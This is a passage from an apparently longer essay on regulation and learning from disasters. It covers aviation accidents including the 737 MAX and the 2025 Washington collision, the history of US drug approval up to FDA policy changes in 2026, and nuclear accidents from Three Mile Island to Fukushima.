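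Investigators soon suspected the software, and within ten days the FAA ordered airlines to tell their pilots how to respond. In December its analysts estimated that without a better fix the fleet might suffer about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA still let the aircraft fly while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed for the same reason, killing 157. Regulators around the world then grounded the model, and the FAA kept it grounded for twenty months.

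The certification failed because it relied on an assumption about how quickly startled pilots would react, much as de Havilland's test had relied on an unusual piece of metal. The second crash is harder to excuse because, after the first, officials had a likely cause, an estimate of the danger and the power to ground the fleet.

### The collision near Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, American Airlines Flight 5342, from Wichita, was about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington when it collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River. All 64 people on the airliner and the three on the helicopter died. It was the deadliest American air disaster since 2001.

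The FAA had drawn a helicopter route along the east bank of the river, under the path to one of the runways. A helicopter over the bank at the route's maximum permitted altitude of 200 feet would pass only about 75 feet below an airliner on a normal descent. Safety depended on pilots seeing each other, as it had over the Grand Canyon. That night the helicopter crew told the controller twice that they had the airliner in sight, but the NTSB concluded that they had not positively identified it. They were also flying too high, partly because the Army had not made sure its pilots knew how inaccurate their altimeters could be.

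Records of the danger went back years. Between October 2021 and December 2024, airliners and helicopters near the airport came close to each other 15,214 times, about thirteen a day, passing within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. Many of these encounters were legal, since pilots may have been keeping clear by sight. In 85 cases, however, the gap was less than 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Pilots had also filed confidential reports. One wrote in April 2024 that landing traffic needed better separation from the helicopters flying up and down the river.

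Controllers at the airport had also seen the problem. After a near collision in the same area in 2013, they formed a group that proposed moving the route east, over a highway. Members recalled that nothing came of the proposal, and one remembered being told that it was ruled out for reasons of continuity of government or security. In 2022 the group asked the FAA to mark three danger spots on the helicopter chart, including the place where the collision later happened. The FAA refused because its chart specifications reserved the term "hotspots" for movements on the ground. The controllers had what Parson calls knowledge but not control, which belonged to more senior officials.

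Other organisations that might have pressed for change never saw the pattern. The airline that operated Flight 5342 had no access to the radar data on close encounters, and the Army took no part in the data-sharing programme. The FAA had the radar data but did not use them to count close encounters between airliners and helicopters. Its automatic system flagged 874 events around the airport in three years. Reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and they classified none of the events as a near collision.

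By one standard measure, Washington even looked safer than average. Airliners carry a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close, and it gave 13.9 of these commands per 10,000 flights there, compared with 21.7 across the country. But the system stops giving them below 900 feet, to avoid false alarms near the ground, so the measure left out the encounters closest to the runway, including the collision, which happened at about 278 feet.

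Thousands of encounters that end safely can also persuade people that their safeguards work. Researchers have found this tendency in how airlines respond to near misses. The NTSB described controllers who had come to treat "making it work" as routine. Some FAA staff feared retaliation for raising safety issues and would speak to investigators only if they had retired or were about to. NASA had begun collecting confidential reports forty-nine years earlier to remove that fear.

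### What changed after the collision

The FAA restricted the airspace at once and took the dangerous stretch of route off the charts in March 2025. Controllers may no longer rely solely on pilots to see and avoid other aircraft, according to KSL's *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*. The NTSB made 50 recommendations in its final report, approved in January 2026. It asked the FAA to define close encounters objectively, publish a database of them, and promptly notify the people involved, so that a helicopter pilot who had flown too close to an airliner would find out.

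In September, the NTSB rejected 11 of the FAA's 33 responses, Ryan (2026) reports in *NTSB: Third of FAA DCA Safety Responses ‘Unacceptable’*. The main dispute is over ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots where nearby aircraft are. In the board's simulations, it would have alerted the airliner's crew 59 seconds before the collision, compared with about 20 seconds for the less informative warning they received. The NTSB had already recommended, after two air tour planes collided in Alaska in 2019, that the FAA require tour operators in busy areas to carry the equipment. In November 2024, two months before the Washington collision, the FAA wrote that existing requirements "continue to adequately address the needs of aviation safety".

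Congress was slow as well. The Senate unanimously passed a bill to require the equipment in December 2025, but in February it fell one vote short of the two-thirds it needed in the House. Opponents objected to the cost and called the system an "emerging technology" (AVweb, *NTSB: ALERT Act Falls Short Of Safety Recommendations*), though controllers in Alaska had begun using the underlying technology in 2001. The House passed a rival bill in April by 396 votes to 10, and a standoff followed (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*). On 17 November 2026 senators announced a deal covering civilian aircraft. The terms for military aircraft, one of which had been in the collision, were still under negotiation (Walsh, 2026, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*).

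### Why aviation could learn from its crashes

Aviation had many accidents to learn from. Higgins counts more than 89,000 worldwide since 1908, with about 185,000 deaths. Most crashes were obvious within hours. Unlike most boiler explosions, they left evidence that investigators could examine, and from the 1960s airliners carried recorders built to survive crashes. The damage from each crash was also limited. Even the worst, which killed hundreds of people, left the investigators, the manufacturers and the rest of the fleet intact. When regulators grounded the 737 MAX, airlines could use other aircraft, the kind of variety Wildavsky relied on.

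This history fits Morone and Woodhouse's mixture of initial safeguards and learning from experience better than Wildavsky's case for trial and error. Much of the record could support Wildavsky, but the trials took place under rules that barred unapproved aircraft from carrying paying passengers.

Airlines also had a strong motive to learn. A crash frightens passengers away from other airlines too, so each company gains when its rivals are safe, and pilots share the danger with their passengers. That motive is weaker elsewhere in the system, including at the Army and the FAA, the two organisations best placed to prevent the Washington collision. The Army does not depend on ticket sales, and the FAA does not lose customers when it leaves a helicopter route where it is.

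## Medicines: disasters that produced approval before sale

A harmful medicine is harder to notice than an air crash, because the people who take it are usually already ill, and doctors expect some of them to get worse. In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has accepted evidence that it is safe and works. Congress built this system mainly through laws passed in 1902, 1938 and 1962, each soon after the public learned that a medicine had killed or maimed children.

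### The antitoxin of 1901

In 1901 doctors treated diphtheria with antitoxin, a serum made from horse blood. A horse in St. Louis named Jim had produced more than 30 quarts of it when he caught tetanus. The city killed the horse, but two officials let some of his contaminated serum go out to doctors, and thirteen children died of tetanus. Soon afterwards, nine children in New Jersey died from contaminated smallpox vaccine, according to Junod (2002), in *Biologics Centennial*.

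The deaths also frightened parents across the country into refusing life-saving antitoxin for their children, and the diphtheria death rate in Chicago rose by a third, according to the Wellcome Collection. Yet the staff in St. Louis had broken no law, because almost no laws covered such products.

The Biologics Control Act of July 1902 filled that gap. It required makers of vaccines, serums and antitoxins to hold a licence and renew it every year, according to FDA's *Science and the Regulation of Biological Products* (2002). The government could inspect their premises and suspend or revoke the licence. Doctors and journalists had called for regulation before 1901, but Junod reports that their calls had produced only talk. After the deaths, the Medical Society of the District of Columbia proposed a bill, and Congress passed it with hardly any discussion.

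The Act covered only biological products. Congress passed a law on other drugs in 1906, but it mainly prohibited adulteration and false labels. A company could still sell a poisonous medicine if the label was accurate.

### Elixir Sulfanilamide

Sulfanilamide, taken as a tablet or powder, was a new and very effective treatment for streptococcal infections. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell it as a liquid, and its chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical used as antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that the company checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, then sent out 633 shipments. Nobody tested it on animals or looked up the published studies that had found the solvent toxic.

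The elixir killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. Nearly all of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists set out to trace the remaining elixir. In South Carolina, one found a bottle on a grave, where the family had left the dead man's medicines, as was the custom. The searchers recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons the company had made.

The FDA had legal authority to seize Massengill's drug only because it was called an "elixir". An elixir was supposed to contain alcohol, and this one did not, so the FDA could charge the company with misbranding. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no power to seize it.

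The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of June 1938 required a manufacturer to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. This put the burden of proof on the company, which the Wingspread participants also called for sixty years later.

### Why thalidomide stayed off the American market

In September 1960 the Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women in Europe were taking for morning sickness. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and doctor who had just joined the agency. According to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026), the reviewers were Kelsey, a chemist and a pharmacologist, each from a different department.

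The 1938 Act allowed Kelsey to refuse the drug. If the FDA did nothing for 60 days, the application took effect, but the agency could stop that by finding the evidence of safety incomplete. Kelsey did so repeatedly, and each time Merrell had to submit more data. Early in 1961 she read a letter in a British medical journal about nerve damage in patients who took thalidomide. She then asked Merrell for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy.

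By the end of 1961, doctors in West Germany and Australia had linked thalidomide to babies born with shortened or missing limbs. The drug had injured some 10,000 children worldwide, and Merrell withdrew its application. West Germany and Britain had no law requiring companies to satisfy a regulator that a drug was safe before selling it.

Kelsey doubted the evidence and had the power to delay approval, but she had not predicted the birth defects. American precaution worked partly because people in other countries were already taking the drug, and the harm appeared there during the delay. If every country had delayed, officials would have needed animal tests or small trials in pregnant women to find the danger.

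The 1938 Act gave the FDA little control over the distribution of experimental drugs before approval. While its application for thalidomide was pending, Merrell gave the drug to more than a thousand doctors as an experimental drug, and they passed it on to some 20,000 patients. At least 17 children affected by thalidomide were born in the United States, some to mothers who had obtained the drug abroad.

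The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of October 1962 required companies to notify the FDA before testing a drug on people and, in most cases, to get the patients' consent. They also required companies to prove that a drug worked, and replaced automatic approval with a requirement that the FDA approve each new drug.

Hooper and Henderson, in a Cato Institute article (2024), point out that the main changes concerned effectiveness, although thalidomide was an effective but unsafe sedative. They are right that the FDA could already refuse an unsafe drug. But the new control over experimental use addressed the way thalidomide had reached American patients.

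### How far the disasters caused the laws

Many scholars of regulation say that a tragedy angers the public, who then push politicians to act. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and Gisela Sin examined this account in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007). Carpenter later gave his own view in a long history of the FDA. According to *Reputation (FDA's Version)*, a review of the book in Asterisk by a former FDA employee, he thinks reform came mainly from the agency and its allies in Congress, who had prepared changes in advance and used each crisis to get them passed.

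The best evidence for his view comes from 1962. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry for years, and the FDA had helped draft a reform bill, but it was failing in Congress. That July, Kefauver's staff leaked the story of Kelsey's refusal to a Washington Post reporter. President Kennedy gave her a medal in August, and Congress passed the bill in October. Because the bill had been drafted before the story broke, Congress responded to an unsafe drug with a rule about effectiveness.

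In 1938 the disaster had more influence on what the law contained. In *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, Cavers held the elixir deaths directly responsible for the clause on new drugs. He had helped draft the original bill in 1933, mostly with FDA officials. The bill spent five years in Congress, where apple growers and makers of patent medicines fought to weaken it, and the New York Times put it on the front page only once. Cavers thought the deaths might have happened even if Congress had already passed the earlier bill. Carpenter says the FDA had already wanted the power to approve drugs, but Cavers thought a general licensing system would have been politically impossible, and doubted that anyone yet had the science to run one.

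The elixir disaster therefore led Congress to add the most important power to a bill that was otherwise ready, while the thalidomide disaster won votes for a bill whose main provisions already existed. Both times, Congress acted within a year of the news. It had taken far longer over steamboats, when no agency had a staff to write bills, trace victims and explain to politicians what the law lacked. Carpenter's account fits the 1902 Act less well, because local doctors and officials sponsored it and Congress did not consult the federal health service.

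Reason Foundation's *The Conquering Bureaucracy* describes the same history as one of officials looking for chances to expand their influence. The powers could be useful whatever the officials' motives. Kelsey used one to keep thalidomide off the market. She had also worked on the earlier disaster as a graduate student in 1937, when she helped test the elixir on animals.

Approval before sale also gave a small agency unusual influence. Carpenter (2007), in *Reputation and Power*, contrasts the power to withhold approval with the power to fine a company or seize goods already on the market. A company that needs permission must satisfy the regulator before it earns anything from a drug, so it designs its research around what the regulator will accept.

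### Exposing a few people before many

Since 1962 the FDA has used that influence to make companies test drugs on people in stages. After laboratory and animal tests, Phase 1 gives the drug to roughly 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, starting with a low dose. Phase 2 gives it to up to several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work and what dose to use. Phase 3 usually involves several hundred to a few thousand patients. Researchers randomly assign these patients to the new drug or to a placebo or existing treatment, to distinguish the drug's effects from the course of the disease. In large trials, an independent committee can review results during the trial and stop it early.

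Clinical trials combine laboratory learning and learning by use, which some economic models treat as alternatives. Regulators take precautions by allowing each larger exposure to a drug only after seeing evidence from a smaller one. That evidence still comes from giving people a drug that may harm them, but they have agreed to take it and doctors monitor them for harm.

In March 2006, researchers at a private unit in Northwick Park Hospital, London, gave six healthy men an antibody called TGN1412. Its makers hoped it would treat leukaemia and rheumatoid arthritis by stimulating certain immune cells. The dose was one five-hundredth of an amount that had not harmed monkeys. Staff gave the infusions about ten minutes apart, so all six men had received the drug before anyone realised how ill the first would become. Their immune systems reacted so violently that several organs failed. All six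 survived, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers. Researchers later found that the monkeys' equivalent immune cells lacked the receptor that TGN1412 acts on.

A British expert group recommended that researchers give a high-risk new drug to one person first and wait before treating the next. Waiting a day after the first volunteer would have reduced the number of men injured from six to one. The group also advised researchers to base the first dose on the smallest amount likely to have any effect in humans, as well as on the amount that animals tolerate. European regulators put similar advice into guidelines the following year.

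The guidelines dealt mostly with the first dose, but the next disaster involved repeated doses. In January 2016, a volunteer in Rennes, France, went to hospital after five daily doses of an experimental painkiller. Staff gave the others in his group another dose the next morning, before they knew how serious his condition was. The first volunteer died, and the European guidelines now cover later doses in more detail.

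### Harms that trials miss

Even a large trial can miss a rare side effect. If a drug injures one patient in 1,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has a 95 percent chance of including at least one case. If it injures one in 10,000, the chance is only 26 percent, and if ten million people later took the drug, it would injure about 1,000 of them.

A trial also tests only the batches its researchers use. In 1954, 1.8 million children took part in the trial of Jonas Salk's polio vaccine, which proved safe and effective. The next year, two batches from Cutter Laboratories contained live virus, and more than 260 people caught polio. The government suspended all polio vaccination until it had inspected every factory, according to the FDA. The vaccine's design was sound, but production had gone wrong, as with the antitoxin of 1901.

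The hardest side effects to detect are illnesses that many patients would have had anyway. Merck began selling Vioxx, a painkiller for arthritis, in 1999. A large trial the next year found about four times as many heart attacks among patients on Vioxx as among those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. The FDA did not get the finding onto the label until 2002. Merck was also running a trial to see whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon. That trial compared the drug with a placebo and also found the danger, and Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004.

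In that trial, patients on Vioxx had 1.5 heart attacks, strokes or similar events per 100 patients per year, compared with 0.78 in the placebo group. At those rates, a three-month trial with 2,000 patients in each group would have on average about eight events on Vioxx and four on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But millions of people used the drug, and a team led by David Graham, an FDA scientist, estimated in 2005 that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

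As with the Boeing 737 MAX, there was an early warning, but people with a stake in the product explained it away. According to Asterisk, the share of Americans who thought the FDA did a good or excellent job of ensuring drugs were safe and effective fell from 61 percent in 2000 to 36 percent in 2006.

In 2007 Congress gave the FDA power to require new safety studies and label changes after approval. Before then, the agency usually had to negotiate them. Congress also told it to build a system, later named Sentinel, that can search the medical and insurance records of many millions of people. Doctors seldom report a heart attack in a seventy-year-old as a side effect, but Sentinel can compare how often users and non-users of a drug have one. Such comparisons are less reliable than randomised trials because users and non-users may differ in other ways.

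### What the 1962 rules cost

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure what patients had lost because the 1962 amendments kept good drugs off the market. American companies had introduced about 40 new chemical compounds a year as drugs in the decade before the amendments, but only about 16 a year in the decade after. Peltzman used the earlier years to estimate how many new drugs a market of a given size would produce. By that estimate, the later market should have produced about as many as before, so he attributed the whole shortfall to the law.

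He found little evidence that the drugs the law kept out were worse than those it let in. He estimated that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on their medicines.

The weak point is the assumption that nothing else changed. The number of new drugs had already started to fall before 1962, perhaps because chemists had used up the easier discoveries. Thalidomide itself had also made companies and doctors more careful. The projection of steamboat explosions after 1852 relied on much the same assumption. Another problem is that counting new compounds gives a trivial variation on an old drug the same weight as a cure.

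Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas (1978) dealt with part of this problem by comparing the United States with Britain, where the rules were looser. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If American research productivity would have fallen threefold anyway, regulation roughly halved it, a large effect but much smaller than the whole decline. This may underestimate the effect of regulation, since Britain also became stricter after thalidomide.

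American patients also waited longer for drugs that succeeded, a delay critics called the "drug lag". Sometimes the wait protected them. The pharmacologist William Wardell thought that practolol, a British heart drug, could save thousands of American lives a year, but its maker withdrew it from general use in the 1970s after it damaged patients' eyes and abdominal organs.

The strongest pressure for faster approval came from people with AIDS. In October 1988, more than a thousand protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland and demanded earlier access to experimental drugs. For someone likely to die within two years, a three-year review was itself an irreversible harm. Unlike the passengers on the *Moselle*, who had never agreed to take a risk, these patients understood the danger and asked to be allowed to face it. Carpenter argues that this attack on the FDA's moral reputation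 changed its behaviour far more than complaints about the drug lag had.

The FDA allowed more use of experimental drugs outside trials. In 1992 it introduced accelerated approval, which lets a company rely on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, but requires another trial to confirm that patients do better. The same year, Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for reviewers, in return for review deadlines. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) gives the original deadlines as twelve months for a standard review and six for an urgent one.

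Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that the faster reviews had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn as unsafe had caused the loss of at most 56,000. A study led by Carpenter found more safety problems in drugs the FDA had approved just before a deadline, but the agency disputed this. Both findings could be right, because a deadline can lead to some careless approvals and still save more lives than are lost. The former FDA employee who reviewed Carpenter's book writes that the lag is now gone, and that the agency has recently been the fastest reviewer in the world.

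### The changes of 2025 and 2026

The 1962 law required evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations", and the FDA usually took the plural to mean at least two trials. By the customary statistical standard, a useless drug has about one chance in 40 of appearing to work in a single trial and about one in 1,600 of appearing to work in two independent trials.

Suppose that companies bring 1,000 drugs to final testing, that 300 of them work, and that a trial detects a working drug nine times in ten. If the FDA requires one successful trial, it will approve 270 working drugs and about 18 useless ones. If it requires two, it will approve 243 working drugs and probably no useless ones. Requiring a second trial therefore keeps out about 18 useless drugs, but it also keeps out 27 working ones and takes more time and money.

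In 1997 Congress explicitly allowed the FDA to accept one trial with supporting evidence. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that the most common number of studies supporting an approval has been one since 2017. In 2024, 66 percent of the new drugs approved by the FDA's main drug centre relied on a single trial, according to BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*.

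The agency's leaders then tried to make the exception standard practice. In 2025 they proposed easier routes to approval for treatments of very rare diseases, which have too few patients for an ordinary trial. In February 2026 the FDA published a draft framework for therapies tailored to individual patients with a known genetic fault. According to Mondaq's *FDA Advances A "Plausible Mechanism" Framework For Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026), the framework relies heavily on evidence that the treatment corrects the fault.

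That same month, FDA commissioner Marty Makary and Vinay Prasad, who ran the agency's centre for vaccines and other biological products, announced in a medical journal that one trial plus supporting evidence would be the default for all drugs. They argued that a second badly designed trial adds false assurance, and that a single large trial can cost $30 million to $150 million. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant quoted in BioSpace's *It's Official* (2026), replied that he had worked on drugs that did very well in the first study and less well in the second. Deva Puranam, an industry adviser quoted in European Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA policy sets new clinical trial requirements for drug approvals*, suggested larger and more rigorous single trials, or follow-up studies that companies could not avoid once a drug was on sale.

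Both officials had left by the time the FDA issued draft guidance in June. The guidance treats a single trial as a routine way to win approval but does not make it the default, according to Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance* (2026). In October the agency announced another plan for more flexible reviews of rare disease drugs (Jensen, 2026, *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*).

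If the FDA accepts less evidence before sale, it has to find more of the harms afterwards, which takes experienced staff and a willingness to act on bad news. The agency has lost an estimated 15 percent of its employees to job cuts, Asterisk reports. At the end of November the government named yet another acting commissioner (Gardner 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*). Outside researchers could do some of the checking, but Kaplan found that results from the studies behind new drugs took longer to be published, on average, than the one year the law allows.

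## Nuclear power: precaution from the start, missed precursors and lost public consent

American officials took precautions against a nuclear accident years before any commercial reactor had one, because nobody could let a full-sized reactor melt near a town as a test. By contrast, researchers can try a medicine on a few volunteers before doctors give it to millions.

The danger of a nuclear reactor comes from heat. Splitting uranium atoms produces heat, which water carries away to make steam. Operators can stop the splitting in seconds, but the radioactive fragments left in the fuel keep producing heat, at first about 6 percent as much as the reactor makes at full power. If the fuel loses its water, this heat can melt the fuel within hours and release the fragments.

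### Distance, containment and insurance

In 1950 a committee under Edward Teller, advising the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), proposed to protect people by distance. It suggested an empty zone around each reactor with a radius in miles of

R = 0.01 × √P

where P is the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. A reactor of 3 million kilowatts, a common size by the 1970s, would have needed an empty circle 17 miles in radius. Electricity companies wanted plants much closer to their customers, so designers offered a substitute, a sealed containment building of steel or thick concrete. It became the outermost of several barriers, after the metal tubes around the fuel and the steel vessel around the core. Engineers call this layering "defence in depth".

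Private companies could own reactors from 1954, but no insurer would cover the worst case. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated the consequences of such an accident for the AEC in *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually known as WASH-740. If half the radioactive fragments escaped from a reactor 30 miles from a city, the accident might kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion of damage. The experts Brookhaven consulted were very unsure how likely a major release was, and their estimates ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion per reactor per year.

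Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Private insurers would provide 60 million dollars per accident and the government another 500 million, and the act capped total claims at the sum of the two. That cap was 8 percent of the damage in Brookhaven's worst case, so the same officials who demanded containment buildings left the public to bear most of the cost if the buildings failed.

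The AEC was responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power. In 1956 its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards doubted there was enough evidence to call Fermi 1, a new type of reactor planned near Detroit, safe. The AEC allowed construction anyway and withheld the advice from the public. Congress then established the committee in law and required it to publish its reports. In October 1966 a loose metal plate blocked the flow of coolant in Fermi 1 and some of the fuel melted, but nobody was hurt.

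By then engineers had found a flaw in the layered defences. The molten core of a large reactor might burn through the floor of the containment building, so a cooling failure could breach the last barrier too. E&E News' *NRC historian details ‘safe enough’ reactor debate* describes how this fear, nicknamed the "China syndrome", weakened confidence in defence in depth and led regulators towards probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts using this method list the ways an accident could start and multiply the chances of each failure that would have to follow. If a valve sticks once in 50 times and operators misread it once in 10, the two happen together once in 500, provided that neither makes the other more likely.

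By 1974, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that the AEC should not both promote and regulate it. Congress created the NRC as a separate regulator, which opened in January 1975. That year the NRC published the first full risk assessment, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen. His team estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 years of reactor operation. They also found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe break that the rule-writers had focused on.

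### From Davis-Besse to Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977 the new Davis-Besse plant near Toledo, Ohio, was still building up to full power. Devanney points out in *A Little Background* that its Babcock & Wilcox reactor was nearly identical to one at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open. Water poured out, the pressure fell, and the remaining water began to boil. Steam pushed water up into the tank where the operators measured the level, so the gauge showed too much water when there was too little. The operators cut back the emergency pumps. After about twenty minutes they noticed the open valve and closed another one behind it. The reactor had been running at only 9 percent of full power, and the fuel was unharmed.

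Two engineers at Babcock & Wilcox realized that the incident could have been worse. In February 1978 one of them, Bert Dunn, warned in a memo that the same mistake at full power might well have damaged the fuel, and he proposed clearer instructions for operators. Another department had a technical question about his proposal that nobody resolved, and the company did not send the instructions. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority had raised a similar problem. At the NRC, an inspector named James Creswell spent more than a year trying to interest his superiors in Davis-Besse, and finally met two commissioners on 22 March 1979.

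Six days later, at four in the morning, the relief valve at Three Mile Island's Unit 2 stuck open. A light on the control panel suggested that it had closed, but the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. More than a hundred alarms sounded within minutes. When the operators saw the water level rise, they cut back the emergency pumps, as they had been trained to do. The reactor had been running at nearly full power, and more than two hours passed before anyone blocked the leak. About half the core melted.

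Mike Derivan, who was shift supervisor at Davis-Besse during the 1977 event, worked out the cause of the Three Mile Island accident from a diagram on the television news. In Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, he recalls his disbelief that staff at the Pennsylvania plant did not know what had happened at Davis-Besse.

President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the accident, and that the company had not told its customers. The operators had made serious errors, but the commission put much of the blame on poor training, confusing control rooms and inadequate procedures. It also concluded that both the manufacturer and the NRC had disregarded earlier warnings that operators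 needed clear instructions. It thought the NRC had concentrated on whether plants met detailed equipment rules, and had come to treat compliance as proof of safety.

The same failure had killed 92 people on TWA Flight 514, although in that case United had at least warned its own pilots. The nuclear industry repeated it despite having far stricter precautions than airlines had in 1974. People living near Three Mile Island received an average dose of about one millirem, a fraction of the dose from a chest X-ray, and the commission thought the main health effect was short-lived mental distress. In *Three Mile Island* (2004), the NRC's historian, J. Samuel Walker, nevertheless calls the accident the most important event in American nuclear regulation.

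### How nuclear companies began to inspect one another

The companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta before the end of 1979. The political scientist Joseph Rees described their motive in the title of his study of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). A meltdown at the worst-run plant could turn the public against every other plant, so each company had a stake in how the others ran their plants.

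INPO sends a team, including staff from other companies, to each plant for about two weeks roughly every two years. The team watches people work, whereas an NRC inspector might mostly check equipment and records. INPO then grades the plant. It also collects reports of faults and near misses from every plant, picks out the important ones and tells other plants what to do about them. Such a system could have passed on the warning in Dunn's memo.

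INPO cannot fine anyone or close a plant. At a yearly meeting, its president shows the chief executives how their plants' grades compare, so the head of a badly run plant has to face the other executives he is putting at risk. Insurers also take the grades into account.

Rees concluded from events at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania that INPO's private pressure depended on the NRC's public power. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little result. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut. INPO then told the owner's directors that their senior managers were the problem, and the top two executives soon left.

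American reactors produced 56 percent of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66 percent in 1990 and 88 percent in 2000. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the end of the 1990s. INPO was one reason. The NRC had also tightened its rules on training and control rooms, and in the late 1990s many plants passed to specialised companies that lost money whenever a reactor stood idle. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram estimated in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012) that this last change raised output by about 10 percent. But most of the fall in automatic shutdowns came before the plants changed hands, when INPO and the NRC were the main new influences.

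The system still missed serious damage. In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten a hole about six inches deep through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick was holding back the pressure. The owner had put off cleaning and inspecting the lid, and the NRC had agreed to let the reactor run a few weeks longer than its staff first wanted.

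### Perrow's case that some accidents are unavoidable

The sociologist Charles Perrow, who wrote a paper for Kemeny's commission, thought that better training and communication would never be enough. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one failure leads quickly to the next, with little time or slack to step in. A nuclear plant is both, unlike a dam, which is tightly coupled but simple, or a university, which is complex but loosely coupled, so staff have time to fix a muddled timetable.

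Perrow thought these properties call for opposite kinds of management. People need freedom to improvise when failures combine in strange ways, but they need to follow a drilled routine when a process leaves them no time to think, and no organisation can do both at once. Extra safety devices may not help, because each adds a part that can interact with the rest. The plate that came loose in Fermi 1 was a safety feature that the builders had added late in construction.

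Perrow recommended abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons, but not aviation or chemical plants, whose accidents do less damage or whose benefits are harder to replace. Most other advocates of precaution say people know too little about a new technology, whereas Perrow thought that knowing more would not prevent an accident.

In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001), the Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins objected that the accident Perrow started from fits Perrow's theory badly. The operators did not understand the stuck valve and the misleading gauge that morning, but engineers in Ohio and Virginia already did. Hopkins blames ordinary failures of management. He is right about Three Mile Island, though Perrow could still reply that a complex plant produces so many odd events that somebody will always have overlooked the one that mattered. Perrow's theory also gives no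 accident rate, which regulators need. A meltdown could be called "inevitable" whether it happened once in a million years or once a decade.

### The warnings before Chernobyl and Fukushima

In the Soviet RBMK reactor, unlike in American designs, fission sped up when the cooling water turned to steam. This was dangerous because faster fission made more steam. On 30 November 1975, during a restart at low power, power surged out of control in part of the core of Leningrad's first RBMK. Fuel melted, a channel burst and radioactive material escaped.

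The Leningrad accident led to only limited changes in design and practice, according to *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7), a 1992 report by the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the UN's atomic energy agency. The organisations that ran Soviet reactors did not exchange information, so the staff at Chernobyl did not know what had happened at Leningrad or why. In 1983, tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania revealed another fault. Inserting fully withdrawn control rods to stop the reactor could briefly speed up the reaction. The designers told other plants and planned changes, but hardly anyone expected the conditions in which the fault would matter.

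Those conditions arose at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, during a test at low power. The operators pressed the shutdown button, the power surged and the reactor exploded. Two workers died that night, and radiation sickness killed 28 more workers and firefighters within months. UN agencies later projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the roughly 600,000 people most exposed. In its 1986 report, the advisory group mainly blamed the operators. In 1992, with better information, it gave much more weight to the reactor's design and the secrecy around it.

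In 2002 seismologists on a Japanese government panel warned that a great earthquake could strike anywhere along the trench off the country's north-east coast. In 2008 engineers at TEPCO, the owner of the Fukushima Daiichi plant, calculated that such an earthquake could send water 15.7 metres above sea level at the site. The company had prepared for a tsunami of less than 6 metres, and the reactor buildings stood 10 metres above sea level. Managers asked a civil engineering society to study the risk further and did not build defences against it. They told the regulator about the 15.7 metre estimate on 7 March 2011. Four days later a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the emergency generators, and three reactor cores melted.

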